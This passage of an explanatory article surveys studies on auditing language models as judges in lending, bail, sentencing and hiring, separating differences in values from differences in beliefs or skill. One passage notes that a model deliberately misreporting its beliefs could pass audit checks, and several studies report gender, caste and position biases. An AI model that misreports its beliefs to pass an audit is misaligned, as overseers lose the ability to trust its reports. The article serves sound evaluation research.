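| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
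| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

If a good rating counts as approval, the models' approval rates ranged from 5.5% to 68%. Their accuracy was near chance. Refusing everyone would have been right half the time, and a regression on the same cues was right 71.5% of the time. This study therefore does not show a competent judge with different tradeoffs. Similarity also no longer reliably predicted accuracy. The correlation between them was 0.77, but it fell to 0.36 when GPT-5.4-nano was excluded.

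In lens model terms, the five models were consistent but badly matched to the outcome. Weller and Barkett measured how well the cues predicted each model's decisions using AUC, which is the chance that the fitted weights rank a randomly chosen approved case above a randomly chosen refused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.94.

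Describing the weights in the loan records helped much less than it had with the court. All five models moved closer, by 0.01 to 0.24, but none ended above 0.21. Self-correction improved two models and made two worse. After reading that it approved too few applicants, Grok rated 99.5% of them good risks.

The models adopted some of the stated weights but not others. On average, the relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth. The weight on sex and marital status stayed near 0.08, which is half its value in the loan records. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, even though its weight on that cue fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models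 may have resisted discrimination, but they can't rule out that the models are bad at adopting a given policy.

These results are even harder to interpret because the data record whether borrowers kept to their contracts, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's past decisions. The weights they attribute to the bank are therefore those that best predict repayment, and are weak evidence of what its loan officers valued.

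The older version that Weller and Barkett cite also has severe labeling errors. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the labels for foreign workers are reversed, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. The records also give single men the same code as women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. Wrong labels don't harm a regression, which uses them only to tell the categories apart, but they can mislead a language model that reads them. These errors may explain some of the models' poor performance.

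### Using invented cases

Even in accurate records, the cues tend to occur together, which makes their weights hard to separate. Applicants with many years of steady income usually have good repayment histories too, so an auditor sees few cases that show which of the two the judge cares about. If two cues correlate at 0.9, a linear regression needs about five times as many cases to estimate their weights as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. Past cases may also include cues the auditor never recorded. If the officer met her applicants and liked the confident ones, and confident people tend to have steadier incomes, the estimated weight on income will include some of her liking for confidence.

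A factorial experiment avoids both problems because the researcher invents the cases and varies the cues independently. In *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, Aguinis and Bradley (2014) describe an experiment in which participants rated 32 job applicants, one for each possible combination of five two-level cues. In such a design, each cue is high for 16 applicants and low for the other 16, and each of the other four cues is high equally often in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average ratings is the effect of that cue. The full set of combinations also reveals interactions, such as when a judge cares about steady income only if the repayment record is clean.

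Each added two-level cue doubles the number of combinations, so ten cues need 1,024 cases. Few loan officers would judge that many, so researchers who study people often use a carefully chosen subset, called a fractional factorial design, and assume that some interactions are negligible. An AI can judge all 1,024 cases several times, and the repetitions directly measure its consistency.

Comparing an AI judge with people requires showing both the same cases and giving the people a reason to take invented applicants seriously. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) recommends telling recruiters that the profiles are invented but that their answers will determine which real candidates are recommended to them.

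Invented cases can also be unrealistic. Combining cues independently will eventually produce a 22-year-old with 20 years of steady income, and a judge's reaction to such an applicant may be a poor guide to its ordinary decisions. The auditor can drop the impossible cases, but this brings back some correlation between the cues. The design also doesn't stop a judge from inferring details the case omits. An AI that reads "20 years of steady income" may infer that the applicant is over 40, and part of its apparent weight on income may then be a weight on age.

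### From choices to tradeoff rates

Sometimes researchers show a judge two cases and ask it to pick one. They can then estimate its tradeoffs with a choice model, which gives each case a value V equal to the weighted sum of its cues. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing case A over case B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose the officer has one loan left to give to either applicant A or applicant B, and her estimated weights are 0.2 for each year of steady income and 0.4 for each year of clean repayment. If A has one more year of clean repayment and B has one more year of steady income, A's value is higher by 0.2 and the officer picks A 55% of the time. If B has two more years of steady income instead, the values are equal and she picks each applicant half the time. The tradeoff rate is therefore 0.4/0.2, or two years of steady income for one of clean repayment.

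A judge's weight on a cue can also be expressed in money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used a language model's choices to estimate how many Hong Kong dollars various features were worth to it. The study also swapped the order of the options to see whether the estimates changed, since models may favour whichever option comes first.

The ratio also doesn't depend on how consistent the judge is. A colleague with the same priorities as the officer but less consistency might have weights of 0.1 and 0.2. He would choose A over B only 52.5% of the time, but his tradeoff rate would still be two years for one. An auditor who compared the weights directly would conclude that he cares half as much about both cues, when his choices are just noisier. *Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* checked for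 this by plotting one group's weights against the other's. If two groups differ only in noise, the points should lie close to a straight line through zero.

The study also gave a confidence interval for each tradeoff rate, which matters because ratios can be very imprecise. If price has little effect on a judge's decisions, the auditor divides by a price weight close to zero, and a small error in that weight can make a modest willingness to pay look enormous.

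### What the fitted weights leave out

Both regression and the simple choice model assume that cues add up, which is often a reasonable approximation for people. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, linear models fitted human judgments well, and more complicated patterns usually explained only a little of the variation. But an officer who refuses anyone with a recent default, whatever their income, has no tradeoff rate for those applicants. A linear model would still produce one by averaging her absolute rule with her treatment of everyone else. Such rules also lower Rs, because the weighted sum can't reproduce them, so a perfectly consistent judge can look inconsistent. Showing the judge identical cases twice would reveal whether its decisions are actually inconsistent.

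Cues the analyst left out cause a similar problem. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, C averaged 0.03 in tasks where the researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 where judges had to work them out. The larger figure suggests that judges were using information the researchers hadn't included.

This is a particular concern with free text. To analyse a cover letter or a court judgment, someone has to turn it into a list of cues, and the list will miss much of what a reader might respond to. For example, Weller and Barkett's regression on 45 features predicted the court's rulings with an AUC of 0.714, well short of perfect. The 45 weights therefore describe only part of how the court decides, and a model could match all of them while handling the rest of the case quite differently. The court's weights are also estimates, so even a perfect copy of the court might not score a cosine similarity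 of 1. Weller and Barkett could have measured this ceiling by fitting weights separately to two halves of the court's cases and comparing the results.

Estimated weights are unreliable when a judge gives almost everyone the same answer. DeepSeek rated 33 of the 600 loan applicants good risks, so the regression had to estimate 20 cue weights from what distinguished those 33 from the rest. A few different answers could have changed the weights noticeably. Weller and Barkett left out Grok's weights because Grok approved 99.5% of applicants, which left too few refusals to estimate them from. An auditor who controls the cases can avoid this problem by choosing applicants near the judge's threshold, or by asking for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions.

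The weights may also depend on what the AI infers about its user. Sun and colleagues suggest that language models may infer a user's preferences from context and choose accordingly. If an auditor's prompt sounds like it came from a cautious lender, the regression may recover the caution that the AI attributes to the lender.

A low weight is ambiguous even when the estimate is precise, because the judge may have missed the cue or noticed it and not used it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested whether language models noticed a cue separately from whether they used it, by asking them directly what the cue was and by changing one cue at a time to see how far the verdict moved. Models could identify cues that had relatively little influence on their verdicts.

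Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for the same gap inside models that were asked whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The models had the relevant information but failed to use it properly. In a table of fitted weights, a judge with this failure of skill could look just like one that considers the cue unimportant.

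## Telling different values from different knowledge or skill

An auditor who finds that the loan officer and the AI give different weights to the same cues may want to conclude that they have different values. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The officer and the AI really do weight the cues differently.
2. Both saw the same information about each applicant.
3. Both hold the same beliefs about what the cues predict.
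4. The gap doesn't come from inconsistency or from the wording of the question.

If all four hold, the officer and the AI must value the outcomes differently. One of them may mind defaults more, for example, or care more about refusing people who would have repaid. (A judge's belief here means the probability that best accounts for its decisions. As with values, the word implies nothing about an AI's inner life.)

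Policy capturing tests whether the judges' weights differ, but not whether they had the same information. The officer may have met the applicant or know that the local factory is about to close, and the AI may recognise the employer's name from its training data. Giving both judges the same written file removes some of these differences, but not those that come from what each already knew.

To test for shared beliefs, the auditor can ask both judges how likely each applicant is to default. The auditor can also show both judges the bank's repayment figures and see whether the gap in weights closes. Repeating identical cases reveals inconsistency, and paraphrasing the prompt reveals effects of wording. To indicate different values, the gap between the two judges must exceed the gap between one judge's own answers. That can be a demanding test, because a change of task alone can more than double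 a model's tradeoff rate. A twofold gap between an AI and an officer could therefore come entirely from how the job was described.

### Two refusals with different causes

Suppose an applicant comes before the officer and two AIs, one pessimistic and one strict:

| | Estimated risk of default | Approves if risk is below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 15% | 20% | Approve |
| Pessimistic AI | 25% | 20% | Refuse |
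| Strict AI | 15% | 10% | Refuse |

The bank's records show the same refusal from both AIs, but the bank can tell the AIs apart by asking each for the probability of default before asking for a decision. The pessimistic AI disagrees with the officer about a fact, and would approve the applicant if it accepted her estimate. The strict AI accepts her estimate and still refuses, so it is the only one whose values differ from hers.

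In practice, the bank needs applicants with a range of risks to find where the strict AI stops approving loans, because one refusal at 15% shows only that its threshold is no higher than 15%. An AI could also be both pessimistic and strict.

Even a lower threshold can come from a belief rather than a value. By the formula for the best threshold, the officer's 20% threshold makes sense if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, and the strict AI's 10% threshold makes sense if the ratio is nine. If a repaid loan earns €1,000, those ratios imply that a default costs €4,000 and €9,000 respectively. Perhaps the AI assumes that the bank recovers nothing from defaulters, while the officer knows that it usually recovers more than half. The bank should therefore tell both judges how much a default costs and a repaid loan earns before it compares their thresholds.

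The same ambiguity arises in criminal trials. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as jurors in sexual assault cases, had a higher threshold for guilt than human jurors. A lower conviction rate indicates a higher threshold only if the models and the humans found the evidence equally convincing.

### What bail records leave out

Auditors often have only past decisions to work with, which creates two further problems. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced both in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they compared an algorithm with New York City judges who decide whether to jail or release people awaiting trial. That decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In one simulation, following the algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people,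 or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

One problem is selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the people a judge accepted. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so if it tests its AI on past loans, it tests it only on people its officers approved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

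Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem because the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The two see similar defendants, so researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and treat the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest as if they had been jailed. The behaviour of the other 80 is on record, so researchers can compare their crime rate with that of the strict judge's 80.

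The other problem is omitted payoffs, which are aims that the measured outcome leaves out. A bail judge may depart from the algorithm because they care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. A loan officer who accepts a few riskier loans to help first-time borrowers will look like a poor predictor if the bank measures only repayment. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for some of these aims and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Those aims therefore can't easily explain the judges' choices, and mistaken predictions are more likely to. An aim that nobody measured, such as keeping a parent out of jail, could still account for some of the gap between the judges and the algorithm.

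### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

More data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden parts. A reward function, R, represents what she wants, and a planner, p, turns those wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only her policy, π, which is what she does in each situation, and must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

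There are always many such pairs. Suppose the loan officer approves people with clean repayment records. She may want to lend to reliable borrowers and be good at finding them. She may want nothing and be following a fixed rule. Or she may want to lend to unreliable borrowers and always choose the action that serves that goal worst. All three accounts predict every decision she will ever make, so watching her in new situations cannot show which one is true.

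Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd accounts are short, because a program can build them from the officer's behaviour with a few extra instructions. A realistic account of what she wants and how her biases distort her choices is longer. Reversing both her wants and her planner also adds almost nothing to a program, so an account with the opposite values is about as simple as the true one. They conclude that an observer must make assumptions about what the person wants or how rational she is, and can't get these assumptions from observation.

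An observer who assumes nothing cannot rule out the absurd accounts. An auditor can accept this argument and still rule out many of them by assuming that a judge's stated probabilities are roughly the ones it acts on. The auditor can also check predictions that follow from this assumption. A determined sceptic could still reinterpret the stated probabilities, since stating a probability is also behaviour.

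### Whether a stated probability is the one behind the decision

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two such checks that don't require knowing what the judge values. They gave four models patient records from four areas of medicine. In one conversation, each model stated the probability of illness. In a separate one, it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or declined to decide.

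If the stated probability contains everything the model has worked out about the patient, knowing the model's decision as well should not help predict who is ill. The decision did help in all 16 combinations of model and illness, so the stated probabilities left something out. The omission was usually small in the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

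The second check was whether a higher stated probability moved the model towards actions that make more sense for ill patients. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, clearly failed to in one, and most of the rest were inconclusive. Passing both checks shows that a model behaves like some sensible decision maker who holds the stated beliefs, but a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

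*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found stronger support for treating models as if they had beliefs. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of the inferred number, especially for the most capable ones.

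Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A quick risk estimate may therefore differ from the one the model uses when it decides after long reasoning. An auditor should let the model reason as long about the estimate as about the decision.

Once an auditor has usable probabilities, the judge's decisions reveal how it weighs each kind of mistake. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same medical tasks and models to estimate the relative costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and declining to decide. Random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. The fitted costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked accounted for only 24% to 58%. The fitted costs had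 an advantage because they were estimated from those same decisions.

Asking for a probability can also change the decision. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own estimate to the decision prompt, the models became less inclined to defer, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. A bank that audits its AI by asking for the risk and the decision in one conversation may therefore see different decisions from those the AI makes in use. It should ask for the two in separate conversations, unless the deployed AI also states a probability first.

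### Changing the stakes while the evidence stays the same

Another way to separate beliefs from values is to vary how bad each mistake is while keeping the case the same. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) does this with 200 cases from 20 fields. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed no courses, and the model decides whether to provide academic support. If missing a dropout is ten times as bad as giving unnecessary support, the model should act whenever the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%. If unnecessary support is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 90.9%, although the student's chance of dropping out is the same.

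A judge can fail this test in two ways. It may raise its estimate of the risk because the stakes are higher, or it may keep its estimate but choose an action that doesn't fit the stakes. Both are failures of skill, but someone who saw only the decisions could mistake either for a difference in values. Yamin and colleagues found both in small models (2 to 12 billion parameters). Extra training made these models substantially more coherent, including on fields and wordings left out of the training.

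More capable models appear to be less affected by wording. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision rule in different forms: act when the probability is above 33%, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at 2:1. The form affected the most capable models much less than weaker ones. But some strong models still have difficulty following instructions about how to weigh different errors. In the medical study of revealed preferences, such instructions usually moved a model's decisions in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes the wrong way.

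Varying the costs would show why the strict AI's threshold is 10%. Suppose the bank tells both judges that a default costs €4,000 and a repaid loan earns €1,000. If the AI had only assumed a larger loss, it should now approve applicants with risks up to 20%, like the officer. If it gives every euro lost to default 2.25 times the weight of a euro earned, it will stay at 10%. If the bank then lowers the stated cost of a default to €1,000, the officer's threshold should rise to 50% and the loss-weighting AI's to about 31%. An AI that stays at 10% whatever the figures isn't weighing these costs, and may be following a fixed rule or ignoring the instruction.

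### Mistakes that no values could explain

Auditors usually cannot vary the stakes for human judges or ask them for thousands of probabilities. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, instead looks for past decisions that would be mistakes under any plausible values. The researcher first specifies which traits might affect what a judge cares about. For instance, a bail judge might treat defendants differently because of race but care about missed court dates only as evidence of risk.

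The test then compares defendants who are alike on the traits the judge might care about. Suppose a judge sees two groups of defendants of the same race. Of those she released from the first group, 40% failed to appear in court, while at most 25% of those she jailed from the second would have failed to appear. She could have done better by jailing more of the first group and releasing more of the second, however she weighs the harm of jail against the harm of missed hearings. Her private impressions from the courtroom can't justify her choices either. The 25% limit has to come from outside her records, and Rambachan obtained such limits from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

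At least 20% of the New York City judges made mistakes of this kind. Rambachan found that they responded too little to the difference between very low-risk and very high-risk defendants. Letting an algorithm take over only the decisions where these mistakes occurred did at least as well as the existing system. The effect of replacing the judges in all decisions depended on how much weight society gives to unnecessary jailing compared with missed hearings, and with some weights the result was up to 25% worse in the least favourable case.

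The test depends heavily on its assumptions. If every recorded trait may affect what the judge values, or if nothing is assumed about how the people she jailed would have behaved if released, some set of values and private information will justify almost any pattern of decisions. Passing the test also doesn't show that a judge predicts well. The test is most useful for ruling out values as a complete explanation of a judge's decisions, and an auditor could apply it to an AI's decisions too.

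### When skill and preference part ways

Experiments that test beliefs and preferences separately suggest that the two can change independently as AI improves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models classic psychology questions on which people tend to depart from textbook rationality. In one pair of preference questions, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. A person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

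Larger and more advanced models answered the preference questions more like people do. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. But on the ten belief questions, which test reasoning about probability and evidence, larger and more advanced models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

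An AI could therefore share an officer's attitude to risk and still disagree with her because it makes fewer mistakes about probability. But giving the typical human answer to these questions is weak evidence of shared values, since that answer changes when the same outcomes are described differently. Telling the models to think like a rational investor also moved both kinds of answer modestly towards the textbook ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

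Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, provide better evidence that competent judges can differ in their attitude to risk. They compared five models with 360 people on three tasks, with 120 people per task. In one task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Every player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, so all have the same information about the odds. The player then picks a colour and stakes a share of their points on it.

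All five models picked the more common colour almost every time, more reliably than people did, but they staked very different amounts. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of their points whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%. People staked little when the odds were close and much more when the odds were better. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek scored higher than people, so their unusual stakes were not a sign of poor performance. Gemini scored lower than people, and GPT-4o scored about the same.

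Some of the difference in stakes may not come from values. When Li and colleagues fitted a psychological model to the choices, all five AIs seemed to treat likely events as even more likely than people did. The AIs still differed in risk attitude in the same fit. GPT-4o and Gemini were more cautious than people, and the other three were less cautious.

In another task, players drew cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. All five models did better than people. Two of the decks had the same average return, but one had fewer penalties. People drew from these two about equally, while three models favoured the deck with fewer penalties and two favoured the one with more. This may reflect a difference in taste, but the players had to learn the returns by drawing cards, so a model may just have had better luck with one deck. The coin task avoids this problem by showing everyone the odds.

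### Which humans, and which standard

Whether an AI diverges also depends on the human standard. Suppose the bank's written policy limits loans to applicants whose risk of default is below 10%, but its officers have been approving people up to 20% for years:

| Human standard | Officer | Strict AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Matches | Diverges |
| Written policy | Diverges | Matches |
| Later outcomes | Accurate about risk | Equally accurate about risk |
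| Law | Complies if the law permits either threshold | Complies on the same condition |

The bank would conclude that the AI needs correcting if it audited against past decisions, but that the officers do if it audited against policy. Repayment records would support both judges' estimates of risk but would not show which of their thresholds the bank should use.

Each standard has weaknesses. Past decisions contain people's mistakes as well as their values, so an AI that matched the New York judges perfectly would also have copied their errors about risk. If a written policy requires officers to consider income and repayment history but doesn't specify how much of one makes up for the other, two judges that weigh the two very differently can both follow it.

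Later outcomes are missing for everyone the bank refused, and the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. Courts, for example, can record arrests but not every crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research suggesting that the gap between offending and arrest is not random. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, an AI could predict arrests accurately while overestimating how much crime people there commit. An auditor who treated arrests as crimes would mistake a difference in measurement for a difference in knowledge.

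An AI judge that decides differently from human judges may be following the law more closely than they do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. If the judges' decisions are the standard, GPT-4o gave the wrong weight to each factor, but someone who thinks that judges should follow precedent and ignore sympathy would say that the human judges did. Posner and Saran themselves argue in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judgment in law without trying to replicate all of it.

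Even a standard drawn entirely from past decisions can be misleading if the people who made those decisions disagreed. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences did and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence, but treated the average as a conservative benchmark and suggested that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

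That conclusion is reasonable if the judges agree about what the crime deserves and differ only through random error, because averaging cancels out those errors. It is much weaker if they disagree about punishment. Suppose half the judges give four years because they care most about rehabilitation, and half give eight because they care most about protecting the public. The average is six years, which no judge chose. Measured against that average, an AI that always gives six years has no error, while every judge is off by two years. An AI that gives eight years because it shares the priorities of half the judges therefore looks less accurate than the six-year AI, which doesn't share any judge's priorities.

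Any consistent AI that gives middling sentences can beat the judges in this way, whatever its values. To find out how much of the judges' variation is error, researchers could have each judge sentence two disguised versions of the same case. If each judge is consistent but the judges differ from one another, the researchers should compare the AI with each group of like-minded judges. They would also need more than two cases to tell which features of a crime the AI and each group weigh most heavily.

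## Hiring: which qualities count

The best evidence that AI can do part of a recruiter's job well comes from a field study of applicants for customer service jobs. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The study covered 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level postings in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The main comparison, between applicants assigned to the AI and those assigned to a human, covers 53,660 of these applications (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

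Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a firm that used an AI to interview some job applicants. Human recruiters assessed each applicant's interview and standardized test, then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, and 17% more likely to be in the job 30 days later. Among those who started work, the AI's interviewees were 6% more likely to last 30 days. About 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse than human ones.

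The AI therefore passed a quality check as an interviewer, but the study didn't test it as a judge. Jabarian and Henkel link the gains to more consistent interviews, which collected more information relevant to hiring. The recruiters may have given each quality the same weight as before and chosen better because they knew more. Changing the interviewer can still affect which qualities count. If the AI asks everyone about night shifts and human interviewers often forget to, willingness to work nights will influence more decisions, even if the recruiters care about it no more than before.

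### Recruiters in Ecuador and their AI counterparts

Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) compared human and AI judges directly in what they call a labor market Turing test (*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*). They hired 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two invented applicants for each of ten jobs, from janitorial assistant to software developer. The applicants in each pair had similar education, experience and age, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they came from Venezuela.

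The researchers then had GPT-4o mini do the same task in three versions, with 277 AI recruiters each. They scored everyone on how readily they picked the applicant that most of the plain AI recruiters had picked. The score works like an exam mark, with the AI majority's choices as the answer key, and allows for agreement being harder on some pairs than others. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the human scores:

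| Recruiters | Average score | Spread within group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI, with basic instructions | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| AI impersonating a particular human recruiter | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| The same, but seeing only what that recruiter had looked at | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Humans | 0 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | −0.30 | 0.98 |

Limiting the AI to the details its human counterpart had opened cut the gap almost in half. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how much of each application the humans read rather than how they weighed it.

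The rest of the gap is not clear evidence of different values either. The human scores resembled those of random choosers, and a mixture of 89% random choosers and 11% plain AI recruiters matched them best. Recruiters who picked carelessly would produce this pattern, but so would recruiters with firm preferences opposite to each other's, because about half of them would agree with the AI on any given pair. Each recruiter judged each job only once, so the study can't distinguish these explanations.

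The type of job explained more of the disagreement than the applicants' identities did. About three-quarters of the human recruiters were more likely than not to pick the AI majority's candidate for jobs that required a degree, compared with more than nine in ten for other jobs. Agreement was also less likely when the applicants' ages differed by more than a year. The evidence that gender, sexual orientation or nationality affected agreement was weaker. The recruiters' backgrounds and personalities explained only 9% of the variation in their scores.

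These results show where the two sides disagreed, but not how much weight either gave to age or experience. The choices also weren't checked for quality, since nobody can say which of two nearly identical invented applicants would have done the job better.

### Weights on a freelance marketplace

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* measures an AI's weights much more precisely. Researchers at Malt, a European freelance marketplace, ran a factorial experiment with 10,800 invented profiles of web developers and 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chance of hiring for all 172,800 combinations on a scale from 0 to 10. A simple weighted sum of the cues explained 90% of the variation in its ratings. Compared with an ideal candidate, these differences changed the rating as follows:

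| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the project asks for five | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | Close to 0 |

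Too little experience therefore cost about three times as much as a serious mismatch in skills.

Some of these weights seem to rest on beliefs. The model marked developers down for charging less than the client had offered, and in its explanations a low rate was a possible sign of limited experience. The prompt also asked how likely the developer was to be hired, which is partly a question about clients, so the weights may reflect the model's beliefs about what clients care about.

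The weights also changed with the project. The model penalized inexperience more heavily for large firms and full-time contracts, and gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation when the work was remote. The weights changed with the developer's name too, although names had almost no effect on the average rating. For men with Arabic names, the model penalized inexperience less and a missing track record more. By the study's figures, the penalty for a missing track record was about 53% of the penalty for inexperience for men with European names, and about 58% for men with Arabic names. An audit that compared only average ratings would miss this difference.

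The study has no human data. The researchers explain how recruiters could rate the same profiles, but none did, so the results can't show whether the model's weights differ from those of the people it might replace.

### Changing a name, a skill or the order

A cue with a tiny weight can still decide between closely matched candidates. A name that adds 0.01 points to a rating won't change the order of two candidates who are a full point apart, but it will break a tie. Names and education had more influence when Gemini ranked three developers against each other than when it rated them one at a time.

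Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found a similar contrast with matched-pair tests. Each of 22 models chose between two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then chose again with the names swapped. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women overall. When they rated CVs one at a time, the gender difference was negligible. Because the names were swapped, differences between the CVs can't explain the preference, but the test doesn't show whether the models believed the women would do better or gave weight to gender for its own sake.

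Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, varied qualifications as well. They wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. They started with applicants who met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Experts in the relevant fields agreed with the intended ordering of the CVs 81% of the time on average. Four AI models then judged the CVs in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100 and direct comparisons.

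Scores showed an auditor more of a model's priorities than yes-or-no decisions did. In 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, scores showed that the model gave more weight to some required qualifications than others, but yes-or-no decisions showed this in only 15. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, yet it shortlisted the applicant every time.

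This may be because MiniMax-M3 often failed to detect missing qualifications, rather than because it was lenient about them. When Roy and colleagues had the models check each CV against a list of qualifications, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The order of the CVs also mattered. All four models were more likely to pick the stronger of two CVs when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. In Rozado's study, however, most models favoured the first candidate. Employers can present each pair in both orders, since they can't assume that every AI favours the same position.

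Roy and colleagues also added surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection against discrimination. They found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting, but some individual gaps were large. One model scored the same software CV, with two qualifications missing, at 55 points for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". Other gaps went in the opposite direction, so these gaps may reflect inconsistency more than a stable weight on caste.

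### When AI prefers its own writing

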